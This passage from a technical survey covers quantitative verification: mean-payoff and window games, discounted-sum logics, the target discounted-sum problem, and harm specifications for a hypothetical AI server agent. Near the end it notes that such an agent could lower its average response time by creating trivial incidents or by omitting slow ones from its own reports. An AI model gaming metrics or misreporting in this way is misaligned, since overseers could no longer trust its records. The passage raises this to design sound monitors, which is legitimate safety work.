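| What is the best value that controllers can guarantee or approach? | computable | not computable |
| Can a controller do strictly better than the threshold? | decidable | undecidable |
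| Can a controller do at least as well as the threshold? | undecidable | undecidable |

Suppose an engineer needs a finite-memory controller and the limit is 5. An algorithm can decide whether some controller guarantees a value below 5.001, and the difference between 5 and 5.001 rarely matters in practice.

### Temporal goals with guaranteed averages

Many specifications only need "and": the controller must achieve a temporal goal and keep each average above its bound. Najib studies such requirements in an extension of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL\*). In ATL\*, the formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ means that the agents in the group C have a joint strategy that makes the temporal formula ψ true whatever all the other agents do. The extension attaches lower bounds on long-run averages, taken as limits inferior. For the robots, one can write

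⟨⟨robot 1, robot 2⟩⟩ with left ≥ 1/3 and right ≥ 1/3: (G F left delivery and G F right delivery)

This is true, but it becomes false if both bounds are raised above 1/3. The temporal part is redundant here, because a line that stops getting deliveries cannot have a positive average. The temporal part would matter if the right line's bound were −1/3, because the robots could meet that bound by serving only the left bay.

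A single strategy has to meet all the requirements at once. Suppose an agent must choose between a safe state worth 0 per step and an unsafe state worth 1, and can never leave the state it picks. It can stay safe forever or reach an average of 1, but not both, so checking the two requirements separately would miss the conflict.

To check a formula, the algorithm turns the temporal part into an automaton and combines it with the game. As with Markov decision processes, the automaton must be deterministic, here because a nondeterministic one may have to guess the future, and the environment could make any guess wrong. Najib uses deterministic parity automata, which give each state a number and accept a run if the smallest number that recurs infinitely often is even.

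The result is a mean-payoff parity game, in which the controller must satisfy both this parity condition and the bounds on the averages. With a single average, solving such a game is in both NP and coNP. The method's complexity comes mainly from the automaton, whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

| Strategies of the group | Full logic, one average | Full logic, several averages | Several averages, no temporal goal |
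|---|---|---|---|
| memoryless | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| finite memory | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | coNP-complete |
| unlimited memory | 2EXPTIME-complete | open | coNP-complete |

2EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. Ordinary ATL\* is already 2EXPTIME-complete, so adding averages does not raise the complexity class in the cases that have been solved. The last column concerns a single question about what a group can guarantee.

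Simpler temporal goals make the problem much easier. One widely used form requires that if certain events all happen infinitely often, then certain other events do too. With m events in the first set and k in the second, an automaton with a number of states proportional to m · k is enough to represent the goal. For a single average, checking whether a group of players can achieve such a goal is in both NP and coNP.

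### From averages to a finite reserve

With finite memory, the algorithm can replace bounds on averages with running balances. Fixing a finite-memory strategy leaves a finite graph in which only the environment has choices. After we subtract each bound from the corresponding values, every reachable loop must have a nonnegative total, since the environment could otherwise repeat the loop forever and violate the bound. Every path consists of such loops and a short remainder, so each balance can fall by only a limited amount, and large enough starting balances never drop below zero.

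For the robots, we can multiply all values by 3 and subtract 1 at each step, so that an average of 1/3 becomes 0. If the robots alternate and the environment always blocks the staging area, the balances change as follows:

| State | Balance, left line | Balance, right line |
|---|---|---|
| staging | −1 | −1 |
| recovery | −5 | −5 |
| left delivery | 6 | −6 |
| staging | 5 | −7 |
| recovery | 1 | −11 |
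| right delivery | 0 | 0 |

Reserves of 5 and 11 are enough, and leaving the aisle clear only raises the balances. Algorithms already exist for games that require several balances to stay non-negative and a parity condition to hold. Najib uses one for the finite-memory case.

With unlimited memory, fixing the strategy no longer leaves a finite graph, so this argument fails. It is unknown whether any algorithm can solve games with a parity condition and several averages in this case. Velner's theorem does not settle this, because his condition needs "or" and both kinds of limit.

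Visiting a state less and less often, which earlier let a run meet its thresholds exactly, can help even when there is only one average. Suppose a single agent can move between a state p worth 0 and a state worth 1, and must visit p infinitely often. Without memory, the best average it can achieve is 1/2, by alternating between the two states. With finite memory, it can get as close to 1 as it likes, but to reach 1 it needs unlimited memory, so that it can keep making its visits to p rarer.

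Najib proves that for one average and any temporal goal, a strategy with finite memory can guarantee any rational value strictly below the best value for unlimited memory. But the memory can become large. To reach 0.999 in this example, the strategy must repeat a loop of at least 1,000 steps. The game has two states, so the strategy needs at least 500 memory states. Each additional 9 in the bound multiplies this number by ten.

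Reserves are also useful while a controller is running. A standard solver returns one move for each state, but that move may be impossible in practice, for example if people are standing in a robot's way. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Strategy Templates*, instead compute the smallest energy level at which each possible move is safe. Suppose a robot can reach its charging station through a corridor for 3 units of energy or by a detour for 7. With 5 units left it must take the corridor, but with 8 it can take either, so if the corridor is blocked it can switch to the detour without solving the game again.

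These templates cover all winning strategies in games with a single energy balance, and all finite-memory winning strategies in games with a single long-run average. Anand and colleagues also combine them with temporal goals. In experiments with a prototype, adapting a template to new goals or unavailable moves was more efficient than computing a strategy from scratch.

### Averages that must recover in time

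A long-run average allows bad periods of any finite length. A window objective limits them by requiring the average to recover within a fixed number of steps λ, wherever one starts counting. For a variable v with the values v₀, v₁, v₂ and so on, and a bound c, the condition is that at every step k there is a length l from 1 to λ with

(vₖ + … + vₖ₊ₗ₋₁) / l ≥ c

If this holds, the run splits into consecutive stretches of at most λ steps, each with an average of at least c, so the long-run average is also at least c. The converse is false in general, but a finite-memory strategy that guarantees a long-run average greater than c also meets the window condition for c when λ is large enough.

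The robots can achieve an average of 1/3 on both lines with a window of 6. When the environment blocks the staging area and the robots serve the left bay first, the right line receives 0, −1, 0, 0, −1 and 4, which average 1/3 after exactly six steps. A window of 5 is too short because the environment can limit the robots to one delivery in the five steps that begin at the staging area, which makes the other line's average negative.

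The window length also distinguishes strategies that have the same long-run average. Suppose the robots alternate between ten left deliveries and ten right ones. Both lines still average 1/3 if the environment always blocks the staging area. But counting from the start of a left phase, the right line needs 60 steps to reach that average. Its balance falls to −10 in the first 30 steps and rises to 20 over the next 30, which gives 20/60 = 1/3.

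Window conditions apply from the first step, so they also limit early losses. If costs are never negative and the average cost must return to at most 0.2 within 100 steps, no single step can cost more than 20 units. A monitor can detect any violation of this condition after at most 100 steps, but it can never detect a violation of a long-run average.

Finite memory is enough to check one window condition. A checker subtracts c from every value and keeps a running total from the first step. Once the total is at least 0, the average since the first step is at least c. So is the average since every later step, because the total before each later step was negative. The checker can then start again from the next step. If the total stays negative for λ steps, the condition has failed.

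Both the length of the count and the size of the total have a limit, unlike the balances in Velner's proof. With several conditions the possible combinations multiply, but their number remains finite. Bruyère and colleagues give these results for window objectives:

| Window objectives | Does the controller have a winning strategy? |
|---|---|
| one | polynomial time if the window length is polynomial in the size of the game |
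| several, joined by "and" | EXPTIME-complete |
| several, joined by "and" and "or" in a standard normal form | EXPTIME-complete |

EXPTIME is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. The last result also covers bounds on the largest or smallest value, either in the whole run or among the values that occur infinitely often. When several bounds are joined by "and", the problem can be harder for windows than for long-run averages, where it is coNP-complete. But with windows, "or" does not cause undecidability as it does with long-run averages, and a controller that can win needs at most exponential memory.

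Le Roux, Pauly and Randour (2018), in *Extending finite-memory determinacy by Boolean combination of winning conditions*, survey which combined objectives a finite-memory controller can meet whenever any controller can. Two long-run averages joined by "and" can require infinite memory, as can one long-run average with a parity condition, but several window objectives together never do. Le Roux et al. also prove a general theorem that explains the result for windows. If objectives meet certain conditions, finite memory still suffices when "and", "or" and "not" join them to any requirement that a finite automaton can check.

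## Discounted sums and the exact-target problem

Window objectives limit how far ahead a specification looks by fixing a number of steps. Discounting has a similar effect but works gradually, giving each later step less weight. For a factor λ between 0 and 1, the discounted sum of the values v₀, v₁, v₂, … is

v₀ + λ · v₁ + λ² · v₂ + λ³ · v₃ + …

A discounted sum depends mostly on the beginning of the run, unlike a long-run average. With λ = 0.9, a unit of harm adds 1 to the total if it occurs at step 0, about 0.35 at step 10 and less than 0.00003 at step 100.

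Discounting often restores decidability. Suppose each step causes between 0 and 1 unit of harm, the discount factor is 0.9, and the discounted total must stay below 5. The steps from n onward add at most 10 · 0.9ⁿ. If the first 50 steps add up to 4.9, the rest can add at most 0.052, so the total stays below 5 whatever happens later. Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, use the term "event horizon" for a time beyond which nothing can change the answer. A run has no event horizon if its total approaches exactly 5 without reaching it at any finite step. This exception leads to an unsolved problem.

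### Operators that discount delay

Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, discount delays instead of amounts. Formulas have values between 0 and 1, and "and" and "or" work as in average-LTL. "Not φ" has the value 1 minus that of φ. The usual temporal operators remain, and each has a discounted version. If φⱼ and ψⱼ are the values of φ and ψ at step j, then

value of φ U_λ ψ = the supremum over all i of the smallest of λⁱ · ψᵢ and λʲ · φⱼ for all j < i

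For a plain fact such as "grant", the formula F_λ grant has the value λⁱ if the first grant comes after i steps, and 0 if no grant comes. The value of a system is the infimum of the formula's values over its runs.

The formula G (request → F_0.9 grant) has the value 0.9⁶, about 0.53, if the slowest grant takes 6 steps, and about 0.48 if it takes 7. A threshold of 0.5 therefore sets a deadline of 6 steps. Any positive threshold sets some deadline, which rules out the ever longer waits that ordinary LTL permits. When operators are nested, their discounts multiply, so a threshold limits the total delay. For example, if the only login comes after i steps and the download j steps later, F_0.9 (login and F_0.9 download) has the value 0.9^(i + j).

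To check a threshold, the algorithm builds a Büchi automaton whose states are assertions such as "F_0.9 grant > 0.5". If there is no grant at the present step, the next step has to satisfy the same assertion with 0.5/0.9 in place of 0.5. The bounds rise as follows:

0.5, 0.556, 0.617, 0.686, 0.762, 0.847, 0.941, 1.045

No value exceeds 1, so the last assertion is false, and seven assertions are enough. With λ = 0.999 there would be 693.

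The method works for every discounting function that strictly decreases towards 0, including 1/(i + 1). For exponential discounting, as here, model checking takes memory polynomial in the length of the formula and the threshold. A nondeterministic algorithm needs memory only logarithmic in the number of system states. Both bounds are the same as for ordinary LTL. If some finite-state controller guarantees a value above v, the method can also be used to construct one that guarantees at least v.

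### Adding a plain average

Almagor and colleagues then add an operator for the average of two formulas:

value of φ ⊕ ψ = (value of φ + value of ψ) / 2

This operator averages two values, not values over time. Earlier work by the same researchers showed that ordinary LTL with this operator can still be model-checked in PSPACE. But if the logic also includes even one discounting function, validity becomes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether every possible run has a value above a given threshold.

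The problem arises when a formula combines the average with "not". The value of φ ⊕ not ψ is (φ + 1 − ψ)/2, which is at least ½ exactly when φ is at least ψ. A formula can therefore compare two discounted values, both of which may be arbitrarily small. The event horizon depended on comparing a discounted value with a fixed positive number, so it does not cover this case.

The proof again encodes a two-counter machine. A run lists the machine's successive configurations, each consisting of a line number, as many x's as the counter x holds, as many y's as y holds, and a separator. At the start of a block of i x's, the formula "x U_λ not x" has the value λⁱ. Call this value A, and let B be the corresponding value λʲ for the next configuration. If the command leaves x alone, the two blocks should have the same length, and the formula tests this with

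(A ⊕ not B) and (not A ⊕ B)

whose value is ½ − |λⁱ − λʲ|/2. With λ = ½, two blocks of three give ½, blocks of three and two give 7/16, and blocks of ten and nine give ½ − 1/2048. The shortfall shrinks as the counters grow but never vanishes. Slightly shifted versions test whether a counter has risen or fallen by 1, and G applies the right test at every command. The whole formula reaches the value ½ on some run exactly if the machine halts with both counters at zero.

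Model checking is also undecidable, but the proof has the same problem as in average-LTL, where errors in large counters barely lower the value. Almagor and colleagues solve it with a second formula that measures how large the counters become. This formula distinguishes a correct halting run, whose counters are bounded, from a series of faulty runs with errors at ever larger counter values.

Some neighbouring problems remain solvable. Allowing formulas to be multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1 keeps the problem solvable, since this acts like a single step of discounting. CTL with discounting and weighted averages has a polynomial-time algorithm. For LTL with both features, Nakagawa and Hasuo give an algorithm that finds a run whose value is within any chosen margin of the best possible. An engineer could use it for "F_λ done ⊕ G_λ not alarm", whose value is higher when the task finishes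 earlier or the first alarm comes later. The algorithm can ignore effects on the value that are smaller than the margin, but it cannot always determine whether the best value is above or below a threshold.

### Hitting a target exactly

The discounted operators measure delays and do not add up amounts. A single bound on a true discounted sum is easy to check on a finite system, because standard methods compute the lowest and highest discounted sums of all runs in polynomial time. Two bounds can be much harder to check, because "at least t and at most t" means exactly t, and nobody knows an algorithm for this even if the system only chooses between two numbers at every step.

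The target discounted-sum problem is to decide, given rational numbers λ, a, b and t, whether some infinite sequence of a's and b's has a discounted sum of exactly t. Jean-François Raskin raised the question, and Boker, Henzinger and Otop analyse it in detail in *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2025), a revision of a 2015 paper.

The natural method is to keep track of the remainder, the discounted sum that the rest of the sequence must have. It starts at t. If the remainder is r and the next value is d, then everything after d must contribute r − d. Those later values all carry an extra factor λ, so the new remainder is

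(r − d) / λ

If a < b, no sequence of a's and b's can produce a remainder below a/(1 − λ), the discounted sum of a repeated forever, or above b/(1 − λ), the discounted sum of b repeated forever.

If λ = 1/3 and the values are 0 and 2, remainders must lie between 0 and 3. The target 3/2 fails immediately because choosing 0 gives 9/2 and choosing 2 gives −3/2, both outside this range. The target 3/4 succeeds because choosing 0 gives 9/4 and then choosing 2 gives 3/4 again, so the sequence 0, 2, 0, 2, … is a solution. Dividing by 1/3 means multiplying by 3, which cannot introduce a new denominator. Only finitely many fractions with a given denominator lie between 0 and 3, so every search either fails or returns to an earlier remainder.

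Now take λ = 2/5 with the values 0 and 1. Remainders must lie between 0 and 5/3, and each update multiplies by 5/2. The value 0 is possible only if the remainder is at most 2/3, and the value 1 only if it is at least 1. For the target 1/2, the search goes as follows:

| Updates | Remainder | Approximately | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 5/4 | 1.250 | 1 |
| 2 | 5/8 | 0.625 | 0 |
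| 3 | 25/16 | 1.563 | 1 |
| 4 | 45/32 | 1.406 | 1 |
| 5 | 65/64 | 1.016 | 1 |
| 6 | 5/128 | 0.039 | 0 |
| 7 | 25/256 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 8 | 125/512 | 0.244 | 0 |
| 9 | 625/1024 | 0.610 | 0 |
| 10 | 3125/2048 | 1.526 | 1 |
| 11 | 5385/4096 | 1.315 | 1 |
| 12 | 6445/8192 | 0.787 | none |

After twelve updates the remainder falls between 2/3 and 1, so no sequence has the discounted sum 1/2. The closest possible sum differs from 1/2 by about two millionths.

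### When the search never ends

With λ = 2/5, at most one value is possible at each step, so the search never branches. It can end in failure, as above. It can return to an earlier remainder, as it does for the target 25/21, where the remainders alternate between 25/21 and 10/21, giving the solution 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. Or it can continue forever without repeating a remainder, in which case a solution exists but no finite part of the search confirms it. Running the search longer would settle the question only if one knew by which step any failure must occur, and nobody has found such a bound that works in general.

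When λ = 2/5, no remainder can repeat once one has an even denominator in lowest terms. Each update subtracts 0 or 1, multiplies by 5 and divides by 2. If the denominator is even, the numerator is odd and stays odd after the subtraction and multiplication, so the division adds another factor of 2 to the denominator. The same happens at every later step. The target 1/2 has an even denominator from the start, so its remainders never repeat. Boker, Henzinger and Otop use this argument to decide, with polynomial memory, whether there is a solution that ends in a fixed loop. They do not know whether any rational target has a solution that never settles into a loop when λ = 2/5. If none does, the loop test settles the problem for this factor.

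The particular values a and b make no difference. Subtracting a from every value and dividing by b − a turns them into 0 and 1, with a new target. What matters is the factor:

| Version of the problem | Status |
|---|---|
| λ at least 1/2 | solvable exactly if the target lies in the possible range |
| λ = 1/n for a whole number n | decidable in polynomial memory |
| solutions that end in a fixed loop | decidable in polynomial memory |
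| finite sequences | decidable in polynomial memory |
| infinite sequences, any other λ | open |

The first row holds because the hopeless gap, which runs from λ/(1 − λ) to 1 when the values are 0 and 1, is empty if λ is at least 1/2. Finite sequences are easier because the remainder must be exactly 0 after the last value. If the values are whole numbers, the remainder can never return to 0 once its denominator starts to grow.

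A temporal requirement can turn an easy case into an open one. With λ = 2/3, every target from 0 to 3 has a solution. If the specification also requires every second value to be 0, only the even powers of 2/3 remain, and the problem becomes the one for λ = 4/9, which is open. The methods for finite sequences, loops and λ = 1/n still work with such requirements and with more than two values.

The gaps also connect the problem to the Cantor set. For λ = 1/3 with the values 0 and 2, the unattainable remainders between 1 and 2 are the middle third of the range from 0 to 3. Each update stretches one of the two outer thirds to the full range, and the search then removes its middle third. The attainable targets therefore form the standard Cantor set, scaled up by 3. For λ = 2/5, the search removes the middle fifth each time. It is easy to decide whether a fraction belongs to the standard Cantor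 set, but no general method is known for the middle-fifth version.

In practice an approximate answer may be enough. The search can then stop once the remaining terms can add only a negligible amount ε. If some choice of values has survived, it gives a sum within ε of the target, and if none has, the target cannot be reached.

### Discounted-sum automata

A discounted-sum automaton is a weighted automaton in which the weight at step i is multiplied by λⁱ. The value of a word is the lowest value of any run on it. Inclusion is undecidable for nondeterministic automata without discounting, and it is an open problem for most discount factors. *Exact and Approximate Determinization of Discounted-Sum Automata* (2014) notes that the only problem with a general solution was whether some word has a value below a threshold.

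Boker, Henzinger and Otop use an automaton with two runs on every word to explain part of the difficulty. They subtract t · (1 − λ) from both allowed values, which moves the target from t to 0. One run adds up the discounted values, and the other adds up their negatives. The word's value is the smaller of the two sums, which is below 0 unless both are 0. So every infinite word has a value below 0 if and only if no sequence hits the target. If the target problem is undecidable, then so are this threshold question and inclusion for discounted-sum automata on infinite words.

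A partial converse holds when no sequence of the automaton's weights has the discounted sum t. The search for t then fails on every branch, and since each step offers only finitely many choices, all branches fail by some depth H. After H letters, every run is certain to end up with a sum above t or certain to end up with one below it, so an algorithm only has to examine words of length H.

When λ = 1/n, every discounted-sum automaton has a deterministic equivalent. The earlier automaton, which computes the smaller of the number of a's and the number of b's, had none because either run could still end up with the smaller count. Now suppose its sums are discounted with λ = ½. If the first letter is an a, the run that counts a's already has a sum of 1, while all later b's add at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 to the other run. A deterministic automaton can therefore read the first letter and follow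 only the run that counts the other one. In general, once the gap between two runs is large enough, later letters cannot close it, and fixed denominators leave only finitely many smaller gaps to track.

*On the Comparison of Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* (Boker and Hefetz, 2023) shows that comparing two automata is still decidable if one uses only the discount factor 1/n and the other only 1/m. Comparison becomes undecidable if a single automaton may use several such factors. The undecidability proof has to simulate counters, which is difficult because discounting normally gives a late decrease less weight than an early increase. *Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* (Boker and Hefetz, 2023) explains that suitable mixtures of factors cancel this effect, so that a letter has the same influence wherever it appears. It also proves that comparison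 is decidable with polynomial memory if the input read so far determines the factor in the same way for both automata. This covers, for instance, an interest rate that changes monthly on a fixed schedule.

The results on finite sequences settle some questions about functional automata on finite words for other discount factors. In a functional automaton, all accepting runs on a word have the same value. Earlier methods could decide in polynomial time whether every word has a value of at most t, but not whether every word has a value strictly below t. The answers differ only if some word has exactly the value t. Checking for such a word is a target problem for finite sequences, with the automaton as the additional requirement, so Boker, Henzinger and Otop can decide it with polynomial memory. Strict inclusion between two automata can then be decided by subtracting one from the other.

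### Random sequences

Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (September 2026) solved a version in which the values are random. Given a finite Markov chain whose steps carry whole numbers, their algorithm computes the exact probability that the discounted sum equals t. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the chain and the magnitude of the numbers, but not in how many digits they have.

The key result is that sequences with infinitely many different remainders have probability 0. The proof starts with a chain in which every state can reach every other. Let p be the highest probability of hitting any total from any state, and suppose that p is positive. From a state and total that attain p, the probability of hitting the new remainder after one step depends on the step taken, but these probabilities average to p. None of them can exceed p, so they all equal p. The same holds after every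 finite path, so the total can always still be hit.

Suppose some path has a different total. Then the remainder it needs to reach the chosen total differs from its actual remainder, and each step multiplies the difference by 1/λ. Eventually the two remainders cannot both lie in the bounded range of possible sums, which is a contradiction. So either every exact total has probability 0, or all paths from the same state have the same total. In the second case, each of the finitely many states has only one remainder. Every finite chain ends up in a part of this kind with probability 1, so the result extends to all finite chains.

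If a fair coin toss chooses 0 or 1 at every step, the discounted sum equals any given target with probability 0, even with λ = 2/3, where every target from 0 to 3 is attainable. If the coin is tossed only once and its result repeats forever, the sum is 0 or 3, each with probability ½.

The algorithm also helps with ordinary thresholds, such as estimating the probability that discounted harm exceeds 5. One can examine the first n steps and set aside the cases where later steps could still determine whether the total exceeds 5. As n grows, the probability of these undecided cases approaches the probability that the total is exactly 5, which may be positive. Bertrand and colleagues compute that probability separately and subtract it, so they can estimate the answer to any precision.

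When a controller also makes choices, the solution extends to controllers with finite memory, even against an opponent with unlimited memory. If the controller has unlimited memory, the original problem returns. With λ = 2/3 and the values 0 and 1, some sequence has the discounted sum 3/2, but no sequence that ends in a fixed loop has that sum. A controller with unlimited memory can produce such a sequence with certainty, while every finite-memory controller, even one that chooses randomly, succeeds with probability 0.

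Bertrand and colleagues describe the original problem as still open, as does *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026). The latter also proves that a problem about games with discounted sums is at least as hard. Checking several discounted objectives at once in a Markov decision process is also at least as hard as the original problem. A tool that checks one discounted limit can rely on standard methods, but checking specifications that freely combine such limits would require solving the target problem.

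## Writing a harm specification for an AI agent

An engineer can limit the total, running average, long-run average or discounted sum of the harm an AI agent does. The choice determines which behaviour is allowed and whether an algorithm can check that the agent stays within the limit.

The agent maintains a company's servers. At each step it makes a tested change, makes an untested change, or repairs earlier damage. Untested changes get more work done but can cause outages.

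| State | Harm | Benefit | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| tested change | 0 | 1 | |
| untested change | 0 | 3 | |
| outage | 1 | 3 | incident |
| repair | 0 | 0 | answered |

Every run starts with a tested change, and after that any state can follow any state. The agent chooses whether to test, skip the test or repair. If it skips the test, the environment determines whether the next state is "untested change" or "outage". One repair counts as the response to all outages so far. Harm is 1 in an outage and 0 otherwise, so average harm is the share of steps with an outage.

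### Seven requirements

| Name | Requirement | Formula | Can an algorithm check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| total | at most 100 outages ever | AG (Sum(harm) ≤ 100) | yes, with finite memory |
| running rate | at every point, outages make up at most 1 per cent of the steps so far | AG (Avg(harm) ≤ 0.01) | yes |
| recovery | whenever the rate exceeds 1 per cent, it later falls back | AG (Avg(harm) > 0.01 → AF (Avg(harm) ≤ 0.01)) | yes, although its logic is undecidable |
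| long-run rate | at most 1 per cent outages in the long run, and every incident gets an answer | G (incident → F answered) and LimSupAvg(harm) ≤ 0.01 | yes |
| response time | incidents wait at most 10 steps on average | AG (cAvg(1, pending, 1, new incident) ≤ 10) | yes |
| reference | never more outages than a reference policy on the same inputs | Agent(w) ≤ Reference(w) for every input w | only if the reference is deterministic or otherwise restricted |
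| controller | the agent can guarantee low harm and high benefit at once, and answer every incident | ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ with −harm ≥ −0.01 and benefit ≥ 1.01: G (incident → F answered) | yes for finite memory, unknown for unlimited memory |

A capped counter tracks the total and expands the four states to at most 408. The running rate and the response time can be expressed in the EF logic with sums and controlled averages, and the long-run rate can be expressed in LTL with long-run averages. The controller's formula uses −harm because Najib's logic allows only lower bounds on limits inferior. Requiring the limit inferior of −harm to be at least −0.01 keeps the limit superior of harm at or below 0.01.

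The model currently violates every limit from the total to the response time, because it has a run in which every step after the first is an outage. The agent needs a controller that rules out such runs.

### An easy formula in an undecidable logic

An engineer can keep the recovery requirement, because it involves only one running sum, and model checking with a single running sum is decidable. The requirement does combine AF with a running average, and Boker and colleagues prove that model checking is undecidable for every logic that allows this. However, their proof needs two running sums.

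A second rate causes no problem as long as it has its own formula. "The outage rate always recovers" and "the error rate always recovers" can be checked separately, with one balance each. But requiring both rates to eventually be acceptable at the same step relates two balances under AF, and the method for one balance no longer applies.

An undecidable logic can still be useful, because most of the formulas engineers would write in it may be easy to check. A single formula, such as "(G match) → F halted", can also be undecidable, but only in the sense that no algorithm can check it on every finite system. In any one system, the formula either holds or doesn't, though it may be hard to find out which.

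The EF logic offers a weaker form of recovery that an algorithm can check for any number of balances at once:

AG EF (Avg(harm) ≤ 0.01)

This formula means recovery always remains possible. The server agent satisfies it even without a controller, because from any point the agent could make tested changes until the rate is low enough. But the model still includes the run with endless outages, so the formula does not guarantee that the agent will recover.

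### What the limits let through

A run could open with one tested change and then repeat a cycle of 989 tested changes, ten outages in a row and one repair. The outage rate is 10 in 1,000 at the end of the first burst of outages and 20 in 2,000 at the end of the second. It reaches 1 per cent at the end of every burst but never exceeds it, and a repair comes ten steps after each burst begins. The run therefore meets the requirements on the running rate, recovery, the long-run rate and the response time, although customers regularly lose their service for ten steps in a row. It violates only the limit on the total, and not until the eleventh burst, after almost 11,000 steps.

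Each limit has gaps of its own:

| Requirement | Behaviour that still passes | Nearest checkable rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| total | all 100 outages within the first 101 steps | at most 100 outages in each period of 10,000 steps, and at most one in any 100 consecutive steps |
| running rate | 10,101 outages in a row after a million steps without one | at most one outage in any 100 consecutive steps |
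| recovery | 10,000 early outages, with the rate back at 1 per cent only after a million steps | counted from any step, the rate must be at most 1 per cent at some point within 1,000 steps |
| long-run rate | a million outages at the start, or waits that grow without limit | the same window, with a deadline for each incident |
| response time | a wait of 9,010 steps after 1,000 incidents that each waited one step | a deadline of 50 steps for each incident |
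| reference | any harm that the reference policy also causes | a deterministic reference, with a separate cap |
| controller | bursts of outages, and repairs that become ever rarer | a finite-memory controller that also meets a window and a deadline |

The windows, deadlines and periodic caps need only finite memory. An algorithm can add this memory to the model and then check any combination of these properties built with "and", "or" and "not". For "at most one outage in any 100 consecutive steps", the memory holds the number of steps since the last outage, capped at 99. If this count starts at 0, as though an outage had just happened, the first outage can come no earlier than the 100th step, and any run that satisfies the window also satisfies the limit on the running rate.

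An agent can lower its average response time by causing many trivial incidents and repairing each one immediately. A deadline for each incident solves this problem. If the agent reports the incidents itself, it can also lower the average by leaving out the slow ones, and only an independent record of incidents solves that.

Suppose each input is a sequence of urgent and routine requests, and the reference policy is a manual that allows the operator to skip tests either for all urgent requests or for all routine ones. The reference then permits as many outages as there are requests of the more frequent kind. This manual is simple enough to analyse by hand, but no single algorithm can compare an agent with every reference that contains such choices. If the manual is rewritten to exempt only urgent requests, the reference becomes deterministic and the comparison takes polynomial time.

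### A controller for the agent

One controller that meets the required averages works in rounds of 100 steps. It makes 98 tested changes and one untested change. If the untested change causes an outage, the controller repairs it at the next step. Otherwise, it makes another tested change. In the worst case, every round contains an outage and brings a benefit of 98 + 3 + 0 = 101. The average harm per step is 0.01 and the average benefit is 1.01.

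No controller can guarantee a benefit above 1.02, because the environment can turn every untested change into an outage. Outages may fill at most 1 per cent of the steps, and each untested change brings only 2 more than a tested one. Repairs account for the remaining 0.01. A controller that repairs only once in 1,000 steps guarantees 1.019, and with ever rarer repairs it would reach exactly 1.02. The benefit requirement therefore rewards the controller for leaving incidents waiting, so it must be paired with a deadline.

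Najib allows the bounds to be joined only with "and". With "or", a controller could meet the specification by keeping harm low against some environments and benefit high against others, without guaranteeing either against all of them.

With the opening tested change, the controller that repairs at once also meets the limits on the running rate, recovery and response time. It still violates the limit on the total if the environment causes an outage in every round, because the 101st outage comes at step 10,100. Any agent that runs forever and keeps taking risks will have this problem with a fixed limit on the total. An engineer has to decide whether the agent should stop at that point or start a new period with a new allowance.

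### Checking one recorded run

Model checking covers every run that a system could have. Checking a log of one run is far easier, even for formulas that no algorithm can check on all systems. A program reads the log from the beginning and computes the running sums, which settles every inequality at every step. It then reads the log backwards to evaluate the temporal operators, because whether "eventually" holds at a step depends on that step and the next one. The number of operations is proportional to the length of the log times the length of the formula. Even the formula that simulates a counter machine is easy to check on one recorded computation, since the program only has to compare each zero test with the sums at that step.

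The same is true of the reference policy. For one recorded sequence of requests, a program can follow all of the reference's possible choices at once by keeping the highest total for each of the reference's states. With the original manual, this means counting the urgent and the routine requests separately and taking the larger number. The undecidable question was whether there is any sequence on which the agent exceeds the reference.

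A log may still not settle whether a requirement is met, because it covers only the beginning of a run. It can prove a violation of the requirements on the total, the running rate or the response time. It can't prove a violation of the long-run rate requirement, or of the recovery requirement as long as the agent can take harmless steps. A monitor can at best compute which values remain possible. *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device whose long-run average power use is 2 if its input is "low" forever. After any finite number of "low" inputs, an average of 4 is still possible, so a monitor can never rule it out. The QuAK tool can track the highest and lowest values still possible, or the running average.

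### When a target is already lost

If the number of steps is fixed in advance, a monitor can sometimes report that a target is out of reach before the run ends. Antonelli and colleagues built their logic of frequencies for this purpose. In their main example, a user asks an image generator six times for a picture of an engineer and wants three men and three women. Each image shows a man with probability 75 per cent, independently of the others. Their formula gives these chances of a balanced result:

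| Images so far | Still needed | Probability of balance |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 men, 3 women | 13.2% |
| man | 2 men, 3 women | 8.8% |
| man, man | 1 man, 3 women | 4.7% |
| man, man, man | 3 women | 1.6% |
| man, man, man, man | impossible | 0% |
| man, woman, woman, man | 1 man, 1 woman | 37.5% |

After three images of men, the set is as unbalanced as it can be, but the target is still attainable. After a fourth, the target is unattainable, even though two images remain. In general, suppose m of n steps are complete, an outcome has occurred l times, and the target requires it r times. The target is attainable exactly if, for every outcome, l is at most r and r − l is at most n − m.

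To express this, the logic has one operator that divides a count by the number of steps so far and another that divides it by the total number of steps. After four images of men, the first gives 4/4 and the second 4/6. The second value can never fall, so once it exceeds the target of 3/6, the series can no longer meet the target. A third operator gives the probability of the next outcome, assuming the series will meet its target. After the balanced first four images, this probability is 50 per cent for a woman, although the generator still produces women only 25 per cent of the time.

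Over a horizon of 10,000 steps, limiting the server agent's outage rate to 1 per cent is the same as limiting it to 100 outages in total. A violation is certain only at the 101st outage, so an operator who waits for certainty will intervene too late. Estimating the probability of a violation can give an earlier warning. If the agent has caused 90 outages in the first 5,000 steps, it can still meet the limit, but only if it causes at most ten in the remaining 5,000.

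The comparison with images does not extend to correcting a bad result. Antonelli and colleagues point out that a set of nine men and three women can be balanced by deleting six of the men. An outage can't be deleted, so for harm, the useful output of such a monitor is the number of further incidents the agent can have without violating the specification.

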